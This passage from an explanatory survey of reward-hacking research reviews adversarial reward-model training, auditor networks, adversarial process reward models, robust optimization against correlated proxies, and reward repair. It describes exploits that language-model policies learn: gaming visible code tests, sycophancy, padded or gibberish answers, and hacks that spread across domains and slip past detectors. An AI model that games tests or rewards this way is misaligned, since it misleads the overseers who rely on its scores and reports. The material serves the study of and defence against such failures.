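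No human checks these labels. The justification for them is a correlation between the gap and the quality of the answer, which was −0.70 among the adversary's answers but almost zero (−0.05) among ordinary ones. A large gap is therefore a fairly good sign of a bad answer, but a small gap is not much evidence either way.

### What the attack found and what retraining changed

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark at the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversary's answer higher than the ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks according to human annotators and two language models. The humans judged 50 samples per method, so their figures below 100% have a standard error of roughly 5 points.

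| Reward model attacked | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Older attacks that swap in synonyms or train a policy for too long succeeded between 13% and 24% of the time with human judges. The exploits were crude. One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Exploits found on one model rarely worked on another, so a list of one model's exploits is of little use for the next.

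Llama 405B missed most of the attacks that people recognized on the 70-billion-parameter model, so a repair loop that used Llama as its judge would have left those exploits in place.

The retraining experiments used smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. This is stronger evidence than rescoring old exploits, because the adversary searched again after each retraining. But the result applies only to this attack, with its particular starting model, reward formula and partner model. A different search might still succeed, and the result cannot cover errors that both reward models share.

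In ordinary training, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the new reward model before their quality declined. Their best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was delaying reward hacking. The reward model's accuracy on a standard set of comparisons, a rough check on how it judges honest work, rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

The full procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. About 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversary's answers are too alike, so the reward model overfits to them. Another method, which adds unrelated answers from other prompts as rejected examples, needs much less compute and was also highly competitive, although its training was less stable.

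### Attacks that the training left out

If the adversary's examples resemble one another, it matters how much training on one kind of attack protects against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured this by training 3-billion-parameter reward models against different attacks and testing each model on every attack.

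Three of the attacks edit a rejected answer until it scores higher than the chosen one. The edits are simple changes to letters and words, word swaps guided by the reward model's gradients, or plausible word swaps that another language model suggests. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeed.

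| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Combination of methods | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

The combination includes the three kinds of training above it and a method that perturbs the network's internal representation of words. None of this training used plausible swaps, and the plausible-swap attack still succeeded against the combined model 97% of the time. The training did provide some protection, because the attack needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49. These attackers had a generous budget of up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates per step, but the extra steps would have mattered to an attacker limited to 60.

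Robustness to inserted sentences depended most on training against that specific attack. Such training nearly eliminated this vulnerability, while training against word swaps hardly affected it. Tamber and colleagues also tested text-scoring models that rank search results, and in those models some kinds of training made attacks not covered by the training more successful.

They also used larger versions of the combined reward model to train policies. These policies drifted less from their starting point, and in one typical comparison a judge model rated their answers better 46% of the time and those of conventionally trained policies better 43% of the time. The combined reward model therefore helped slightly in ordinary use, even though it still failed under a determined attack.

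### Auditing a reward model without changing it

Retraining on exploits corrects the reward model itself. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead freeze the reward model and train a second network, which they call the Auditor, to recognize when a high score is undeserved. Its opponent, which they call the Hacker, is a language model that looks for exploits.

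The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations (the numbers from which the last layer computes the score) as input, rather than the answer itself, and returns the probability A that the answer is genuine. It uses the activations because high scores don't distinguish genuine answers from exploits. In a set of 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits with similarly high scores, the average scores differed by only 0.02. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21.

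The Hacker's reward is R + λ log A, minus a penalty for straying from its starting model. R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and λ is 0.5. The log term subtracts 0.05 points when A is 90% and 1.5 points when A is 5%, so the Hacker has to find answers that score highly and also look genuine.

Training the Auditor requires examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are answers that people preferred, checked against the true measure of the task. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring answers are simply good. To sort them, Beigi and colleagues compute

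S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the Hacker's score minus the preferred answer's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer matches the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one, in activation space. Suppose the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers score 1, 2 and 4. Then G is (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2. If C is 0.9, the directions nearly agree and S is only 0.2, so the Hacker's answer may just be very good. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, and the answer is a likely exploit.

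The Hacker and the Auditor then take turns. The Auditor trains only while the Hacker is evading it, and it also retrains on stored exploits that it missed earlier.

### Multiplying the reward by the Auditor's confidence

Once this game is over, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

gated reward = R × A^γ,

where a larger γ makes the gate stricter. With γ = 2, an exploit with a score of 5 and a 5% probability of being genuine earns 5 × 0.05² = 0.0125. An honest answer with a score of 4 and a probability of 90% earns 4 × 0.9² = 3.24. The exploit's lead of 1 point becomes a deficit of more than 3.

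Gating works only for positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number shrinks a penalty instead of a reward. Subtracting 6 points from every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so the result is an equally valid reward model, but the exploit now scores −1 and the honest answer −2. After gating, the exploit scores −0.0025 and the honest answer −1.62, which widens the exploit's lead from 1 point to about 1.6. A designer can avoid this by making all scores positive before applying the gate. Beigi and colleagues do not discuss the problem, which doesn't arise for the exploits they analysed because those all scored above 0.85.

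The experiments covered three kinds of reward hacking. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, length bias means padding answers, and code gaming means manipulating the visible tests or writing programs that pass only those tests. The table shows the code gaming results for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Training | Answers that game the tests (%) | Problems solved on held-out tests (%) |
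|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO with the original reward model | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| Adv-RM | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The fourth row separates two possible causes of the drop in gaming. Replacing Adv-RM's exploits with the Hacker's lowered the gaming rate by about 4 points, and using an Auditor instead of retraining lowered it by another 14. The gated policy also solved the most problems, so honest work did not suffer. A gate stricter than the best setting reduced gaming further but began to take too much reward from genuine answers.

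Beigi and colleagues attribute the 14 points to the Auditor checking every answer throughout training, whereas they consider retraining a reward model a one-time fix. However, the retrained reward model also scores every answer, and the Auditor no longer learns once frozen. The gated reward is therefore also a fixed evaluator, and a policy can raise it by writing exploits that the Auditor classifies as genuine. Beigi and colleagues argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on the Auditor than the Hacker did, but the final policy still games the tests almost five times as often as the model did before reinforcement learning.

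The evaluator can instead be updated as the policy changes. *CoRe* (2026) does this for video generation by continually refitting the reward model on the generator's latest videos. With a fixed reward model, the score rose while image quality declined. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that a policy and evaluator updated together may converge on a form of hacking that is harder to detect.

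### Exploits transfer more easily than their detection

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether gaming spreads beyond the training domain. A Hacker trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic, and its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. One trained on sycophancy gamed code in 28.3% of cases, up from 4.2%. A designer who leaves exploits open in one domain may therefore see exploitation in others.

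Detection transferred less evenly. The usual measure is the probability that the Auditor ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so 0.5 is chance. The Auditors scored 0.79 to 0.84 within their own domains and 0.75 to 0.77 when transferred between sycophancy and length bias, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when transferred to or from code gaming.

The effect on policies followed the same pattern. Each row below shows an Auditor trained on one domain and then used in all three.

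| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length bias | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| All three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

The sycophancy Auditor reduced code gaming, an exploit not on its list, by 13 points, about a third of the specialized Auditor's reduction. Nearly half of the policy's programs still gamed the tests. The policy may also move toward the exploits the Auditor is worst at detecting. Training on all three domains came close to the specialized results, which suggests that a longer list of exploits reduces performance only slightly here.

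The method also needs access to the reward model's activations, so auditors cannot use it on a model that a company offers only as a service. It looks for scores that the preference data do not support, so if the people who compared the answers preferred something harmful, it will not flag an answer that provides it.

### Attacking single steps of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. This gives the adversary a narrower job, and makes it easier to establish that its work is wrong. In November 2025, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, described a game in which a Generator takes a correct step from a mathematical solution and tries to corrupt it without the reward model noticing. The players receive these rewards:

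| The Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

A program tests whether the step is wrong by comparing it with the original and checking the algebra and the numbers. It also rejects changes too large to be plausible. The reward model trains on equal shares of original and corrupted steps, including some corrupted by earlier versions of the Generator.

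The Generator's errors became subtler. In a problem about a die, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the question in a way that looked sensible on its own. Near the end, it computed both cases correctly but then took a plain average instead of the required weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues prove that the game has at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. This follows from a general theorem, because both players have finitely many actions and can randomize among them. At the equilibrium, the reward model does as well as it can against the Generator's strategy, but it may still miss errors. Juneja and colleagues add in a footnote that neural networks may be unable to represent the equilibrium, that training may not find it, and that they do not claim to have found it.

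They also state that training converges quickly to a unique equilibrium once both players are penalized for moving away from their starting points. They argue that the penalty makes each player's objective strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward in that player's own strategy. This property alone doesn't guarantee convergence. Suppose one player chooses x to maximize 3xy − x²/2 and the other chooses y to maximize 3xy − y²/2. Both objectives are strongly concave in this sense, but if both players start at 1 and climb their gradients, x and y grow without limit. Convergence also requires the interaction between the players to be weak enough or suitably opposed, and the argument doesn't establish this for their game. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

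In the experiments, the reward model guided four language models by scoring up to five candidates for each step. It had trained only on problems from the MATH dataset. The table compares it with the best competing process reward model, averaging results across the four language models.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MATH500, from the training collection | −0.9 |
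| JEEBench | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.2 |
| AIME25 | +2.6 |
| AMC | +1.6 |

The gains appear only on unseen collections, as one would hope from adversarial training. Averaged over all five collections, the gains are 2.3 points, less than the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues report in their summary. They also adapted Adv-RM to single steps, and it did worse than their method on every benchmark they tried.

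A policy trained with the reward model reached 86.8% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 83.0% for the competing reward model and 80.0% for a reward based only on the final answer. However, the policy's reward included the sum of the scores for all its steps, so it could gain by padding its solutions. Five steps scored at 0.9 add 4.5 points, while ten trivial but correct steps scored at 0.95 add 9.5. The Generator could never have exposed this exploit, because every step in such a solution is correct and the fault lies in summing the scores.

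The reward model also accepted some wrong steps. One solver applied a theorem about alternating series to a series whose terms do not alternate, and another used an inequality for concave functions where the function was not concave. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the Generator rarely managed to produce errors of this kind, so the reward model had little chance to learn them. A more capable Generator might help, since accuracy improved more when they enlarged the Generator from 8 billion to 13 billion parameters than when they enlarged the reward model by the same amount.

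## Optimizing against every reward in a described set

Retraining against an adversary covers the exploits that the adversary finds. In robust optimization, the designer instead describes a set of possibilities, called an uncertainty set, and chooses the option whose worst result within that set is as good as possible.

Random audits already work this way. If an audit always catches cheating and leaves the cheater with a net loss of 4 points, auditing a third of all attempts makes every exploit that gains at most 2 points unprofitable on average, but does not deter one that gains 3. Unlike a list of known exploits, this guarantee covers exploits that nobody has written down, as long as they fall inside the described set.

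For a policy in training, the set usually contains possible true rewards. The designer knows the proxy reward but not the true one, so the policy should do well under every true reward that fits what the designer knows:

max over π, min over R in the set, of the average of R under π.

A designer can check one inequality per exploit when the list of exploits is finite. A set of rewards usually has infinitely many members, so the designer needs a formula for the worst reward in the set.

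### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Designers tend to choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a few self-driving cars that help regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But a policy trained to maximize average speed blocks the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never get onto the highway.

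Laidlaw and colleagues base a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They pick a reference policy, such as typical human driving, and compute its occupancy measure, the share of its visits that go to each combination of situation and action. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across this behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

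This standard is much looser than that of Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy hackable if it reverses even one preference between two policies. It also lets the proxy be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour the reference policy never shows, such as parking on a ramp.

### The worst reward in the set

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat every reward that has correlation r with the proxy as a possible true reward. They rescale the proxy and all these rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. This doesn't change which policy is best.

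Every reward R in the set then has the form

R = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × Z,

where Z also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Z stands for everything in the true reward that the proxy does not measure, and an imagined adversary may choose it.

The set describes rewards by how they behave under the reference policy, but the designer cares about the new policy. A change of measure connects the two. Let L be the new policy's share of a behaviour divided by the reference policy's share. The new policy's average of any reward equals the reference policy's average of L times that reward, since a behaviour that has become twice as common counts double. The new policy's average true reward is therefore

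r × E[proxy] + √(1 − r²) × (the reference policy's average of L × Z),

where E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy score.

The adversary wants the last term to be as negative as possible, so it gives Z low values where L is high. Its freedom is limited, because Z must average zero and be uncorrelated with the proxy. The total variation in L is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = the sum of (new share)² / (reference share) over all behaviours, minus 1,

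and the part of this variation that lines up with the proxy is E[proxy]². Only the remainder is available to the adversary, and the lowest average it can reach is −√(χ² − E[proxy]²).

This gives Theorem 1 of Liu, Sun and Zheng. If the true reward belongs to the set, and the new policy shows only behaviour that the reference policy also shows, then

true improvement over the reference ≥ r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²).

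The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. Their method, max-min policy optimization, trains the policy to maximize the right-hand side.

Suppose r is 0.6, so √(1 − r²) is 0.8. An agent has four kinds of action, and the reference policy uses them equally often. Two new policies use only the actions that the proxy scores at +1, so E[proxy] is 1 for both.

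| Action | Proxy | Reference policy | Concentrated policy | Balanced policy | Worst-case true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 25% | 85% | 68% | −0.53 |
| Second | +1 | 25% | 15% | 32% | 1.73 |
| Third | −1 | 25% | 0% | 0% | −0.60 |
| Fourth | −1 | 25% | 0% | 0% | −0.60 |

For the concentrated policy χ² is about 2, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.6 − 0.8 × √(2 − 1) = −0.2. For the balanced policy χ² is about 1.25, and the guarantee is 0.6 − 0.8 × √(1.25 − 1) = +0.2.

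The two policies differ only in how strongly they favour one high-scoring action over the other, and the proxy gives no information about which to favour. In the worst case, the favoured action is an exploit worth −0.53, but the balanced policy takes the other action often enough to come out ahead. An even split would raise the guarantee to 0.6, the most any policy can achieve here.

### Penalizing distance from the reference policy

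Laidlaw and colleagues had derived an earlier bound from the same assumptions:

true improvement ≥ (E[proxy] − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

The bound gives −0.22 for the concentrated policy, 0.18 for the balanced one and 0.33 for the even split. These values are lower than the newer formula's because the bound penalizes every change in behaviour, including changes that the proxy already accounts for. The newer formula gives the exact worst case, so no valid bound from the same assumptions can be higher.

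Laidlaw and colleagues' training method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Ordinary training from human feedback also penalizes departures from a reference policy, but it compares the actions chosen in each situation rather than the overall behaviour that results. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time chooses almost the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost none of the penalties that compare only actions can guarantee a lower limit on the change in true reward.

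The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also grows slowly. When a behaviour becomes 1,000 times as common, each occurrence adds about 7 to the KL divergence but about 1,000 to χ².

They tested these penalties in five environments. The traffic proxy is average speed. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy rewards cheap treatment instead of health. In a small grid world, a robot should water tomatoes but gets a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. In the language task, a small reward model is the proxy for a larger one. The table gives the true return, where higher is better.

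| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
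| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policy did much worse than the reference policy in every environment. The occupancy penalty recovered most of the possible gain in the traffic, glucose and tomato environments but little of it in the pandemic environment. In the language task each answer is a single action, so penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to select the best penalty strength for these results, which a designer who lacks the true reward cannot do.

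### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

Both bounds apply only to behaviour that the reference policy also shows. A reward can assign any value to other behaviour without changing its correlation with the proxy, so the worst case has no lower limit for a policy that ever behaves in these other ways. New exploits may be behaviour of this kind, because the designer chose the proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind.

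The guarantee covers rare behaviour, but only weakly. Suppose an exploit accounts for one in 10,000 of the reference policy's actions and a new policy uses it 10% of the time. That adds 0.1²/0.0001 = 100 to χ². With r at 0.6 and E[proxy] at 1, the guaranteed improvement drops to about −7 standard deviations. A language model gives almost any text a positive probability, so nearly every exploit is formally covered, but the probabilities can be so small that the guarantee is worthless.

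Measuring r more carefully would not reveal such an exploit. If one action in 10,000 is an exploit that the proxy scores at 3 and whose true value is −10, it changes the average product of the two rewards by only 0.003. A sample of several hundred actions would probably not include it.

The ratio L also has to be estimated, usually with a classifier trained to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original ORPO code hardly trained this classifier. In the traffic environment, its loss stayed near 1.4, the value for pure guessing, and proper training brought it below 0.2. In the same environment, the original ORPO policy spent 0.038% of its time on behaviour missing from the reference policy. This fell to 0.018% with the better classifier, and the max-min policy showed no such behaviour.

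In the pandemic and glucose environments, the classifier flagged no unseen behaviour for any policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect it was not fully trained or could not detect rare events. A designer may therefore not notice when a policy leaves the region the guarantee covers.

### Guaranteed and actual returns

Liu, Sun and Zheng trained max-min policies in the same five environments and compared them with ORPO. The worst-case returns below are in standard deviations relative to the reference policy and exclude behaviour identified as unseen using the classifier or a large sample. The true returns are in each environment's own units.

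| Environment | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True return, reference | True return, ORPO | True return, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Language | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

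The max-min policies have the better worst case everywhere, often by a huge factor, but all their worst cases are negative. The reference policy's guaranteed improvement is exactly 0, because its E[proxy] and χ² are both zero. By the method's own criterion, keeping the reference policy would have been better, so training evidently fell well short of the max-min optimum. The theorem does not certify any of these policies as an improvement, although all five did improve on the reference policy under the true reward.

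In the tomato environment, ORPO with the better classifier had a worst case of −1.09, which was better than the max-min policy's. The max-min policy spent less time on unseen behaviour (0.001%, against 0.003% for ORPO), but this would give it the better worst case only if unseen behaviour can be more than about 13,000 standard deviations worse than average.

The max-min policies gave up a moderate amount of average-case performance. In the traffic, tomato and language environments, they achieved between 65% and 75% of ORPO's improvement over the reference policy. They did slightly better than ORPO in the glucose environment. In the pandemic environment, ORPO did worse than the reference policy in these runs, unlike in the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues. The max-min policy did not fall below the reference policy there.

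### The price of robustness

A larger uncertainty set protects against more possible rewards but permits fewer policies. In the example with four actions, the guarantees depend on the correlation that the designer assumes:

| Assumed r | Even split | Balanced policy | Concentrated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | −0.06 | −0.52 |

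At a correlation of 0.8, all three policies are guaranteed to improve on the reference, and at 0.4 only the even split is. If the true correlation is 0.6, a designer who assumes 0.4 needlessly rejects the balanced policy, and one who assumes 0.8 accepts a concentrated policy that may be worse than the reference.

For a policy with a positive proxy score, the worst case improves as r rises, so the designer can safely use a lower limit for r. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest estimating this limit from a sample of the reference policy's actions whose true reward is known. If 100 independent actions show a correlation of 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Setting r to the lower end of that interval reduces the balanced policy's guarantee from 0.20 to about 0.01.

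They had no such estimate in their experiments, so they tried several values of r in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. However, each value defines a different set, so the policies they compared had faced different adversaries. The choice of r mattered a great deal. In traffic, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 produced a policy better than the reference. In the tomato environment, values from 0.2 to 0.6 gave true returns between 6.7 and 8.2, while 0.1 gave 0.13 and values of 0.7 or more gave about 1 or less.

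Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute the poor results at low r to excessive caution. Caution alone should have left the tomato policy close to the reference policy's return of 5.96, so a training failure seems at least as likely.

Knowledge about the true reward can reduce the performance lost by optimizing against every reward in the set. One variant of the method limits the set to weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. With the proxy's features, its guaranteed improvement is 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. It also achieved higher true returns than the general method, −675 against −750 in traffic and −9.9 against −11.0 in the pandemic.

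However, the true traffic reward depends on commuting time, and the true pandemic reward includes political cost. The proxy's features include neither, so the true reward was outside the smaller set that had made the guarantee positive. When Liu, Sun and Zheng recalculated the worst case with the features of the true reward, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Against all correlated rewards, the variant's worst case was −11,900 in traffic and −682,000 in the pandemic.

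Another way to reduce caution is to change what counts as the worst case. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures it by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward. Suppose a cautious policy earns 0 under each of two possible rewards, while a bold one earns 10 under the first and −1 under the second. The cautious policy has the better worst-case return, but its regret under the first reward is 10. The bold policy's largest regret is 1, so minimizing the largest regret selects it. The designer has to accept that the bold policy will earn less than the cautious one if the second reward is the true one.

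### Sets of plausible reward models

When people's comparisons are the only evidence about the true reward, the uncertainty set can contain every reward model that fits those comparisons reasonably well. A pessimistic method trains the policy against whichever of these models scores its answers lowest.

Developers who penalize departures from a reference policy already do something similar. *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly An Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and Grau-Moya, 2022) showed that such penalties are equivalent to hedging against a limited set of changes to the reward, with guarantees that hold within this set. The choice of penalty therefore implies an uncertainty set, even if the developer never specifies one.

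*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives a penalty from human comparisons. An adversary chooses the reward model that minimizes the sum of its loss on the comparisons and the average score it gives the policy's answers. Scoring an answer low increases the loss if it contradicts the comparisons, so the adversary can lower the scores of answers that people preferred less than those of answers unlike any in the data.

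Under mild conditions, this game reduces to ordinary training with two losses. One is a preference loss, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The other is a supervised loss, which trains the policy to imitate good answers, such as the ones people preferred. Developers had already combined the two, and Liu, Lu and colleagues showed that the supervised loss acts as the adversary.

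An example with three possible answers, a, b and c, illustrates the effect. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data point is that somebody preferred a to b.

| Policy | a | b | c | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Preference loss only (one possible result) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Preference loss and supervised loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

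The preference loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of b and a. Once b's probability is zero, the loss is at its minimum, however the remaining probability is divided between a and c. Half of it can go to c, the worst answer, which leaves the policy worse than before training. The supervised loss keeps falling until all the probability is on a.

Their theorem compares the trained policy with any competing policy. The shortfall is at most of the order of

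C² × √(complexity of the reward models / number of comparisons),

where C is larger when the comparisons cover the competitor's answers less well. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The guarantee is thus only as good as the best policy whose answers the data cover.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the reward models considered and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Pessimism therefore does not protect against flattery that people consistently prefer. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter chat models, which are small by current standards, the combined loss outperformed DPO.

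The size of the set can also vary with the reward model's confidence. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* estimates this confidence from the reward model's last internal layer and trains the policy to maximize the lowest reward within the estimated uncertainty. An exploit that the reward model scores highly and confidently would still earn a high reward.

### Repairing a proxy until it beats a reference policy

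All these methods stay cautious because they never learn more about the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair, which instead collects feedback where the proxy seems to go wrong and adds a learned correction to the proxy reward of each step.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the repaired proxy and samples complete runs from this policy and from a reference policy. A person compares the runs, and a neural network learns a correction from all the comparisons so far. The new proxy is the original proxy plus this correction.

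Comparisons alone do not determine the correction. Suppose the proxy gives an exploit 10 points and an honest run 6, and the person prefers the honest run. The correction could add 5 points to the honest run or take 5 from the exploit. The training loss favours taking points from the exploit, because it penalizes any correction to the preferred run. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the loss penalizes corrections to both runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because in most known cases of reward hacking, the proxy gives too much reward for something. The penalties fade over the rounds, so later comparisons can override the assumption that the proxy's error is excess reward.

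They guarantee that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes that people judge a run by its regret, which is how much its choices lose compared with the best possible choices. The policy is optimal for the repaired proxy, so its runs have no regret under that proxy and rank at least as high as any run of the reference policy. Because the policy hasn't changed, people have already compared these same runs, and the repaired proxy matches all their judgments. The policy's runs therefore have no more true regret than the reference policy's.

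This requires flawless judgments, a comparison of every possible pair of runs, a proxy that fits every comparison, and training that finds the optimal policy. It also doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the assumption about regret strong. Their experiments did not satisfy it, because a program generated noisy preferences from the runs' total true reward.

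The method outperformed the reference policy in all four test environments (traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato). Within the available number of comparisons, it also matched or beat every competing method, including ones that learn a reward from scratch. These results held when the reference policy was a randomly initialized network, where the theorem guarantees only that the method will do no worse than a random policy.

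Unlike a guarantee over an uncertainty set, this one covers only the policy that training has reached, and the repaired proxy may still reward exploits that this policy does not use. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimized policies against the finished proxies for longer, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments but eventually declined in the glucose environment. The theorem does not rule out this decline, because the longer training changed the policy and nobody had compared the new policy's runs with the reference policy's.

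## How policies respond when some exploits stay open

An evaluator that withstands a few deliberate attacks can still fail during training, because reinforcement learning scores thousands of attempts and can make a rare exploit common.

Suppose a policy uses an exploit once in 1,000 attempts. A test with three attempts has a 0.3% chance of showing it. Over 10,000 training attempts, the policy would use it about ten times even if the exploit never became more common. If each training step raises the odds of the exploit relative to honest work by 5%, after 200 steps the policy uses it in about 95% of attempts.

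But training can strengthen only what the policy already does sometimes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulated policy, whose reward depended on the hidden quality of each action but not on a second trait. The trait became more common when it was correlated with quality, but its frequency could not change when no action displayed it. An attacker told to cheat may therefore find exploits that a policy in training never tries, and miss some that training would amplify.

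### How the share of hacked answers grows

How common an exploit is at the start can determine whether training does more good than harm. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check decides the reward. Its verifier is fixed and accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, called hacks. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, the rate of correct answers is p × (1 − q).

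The verifier gives the same reward to every answer it accepts, whether correct or hacked, so the average reward depends only on the acceptance rate. If acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 30% to 70%, the average reward goes up by 30 points, but correct answers fall from 35% to 24% of all attempts.

Two effects determine whether the hacked share grows. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is that hacks contribute more to each training update when there are more of them among the accepted answers. The second, leakage, occurs when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct answers. Leakage can also be negative, making hacks less likely relative to correct answers.

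In the simplest case, the policy chooses among one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, and training adjusts a separate preference for each. The condition then reduces to q > 1/2, so training increasingly favors whichever accepted answer is more common at the start. In a real network the answers share features, and a hack that starts out less common than the correct answer can still overtake it.

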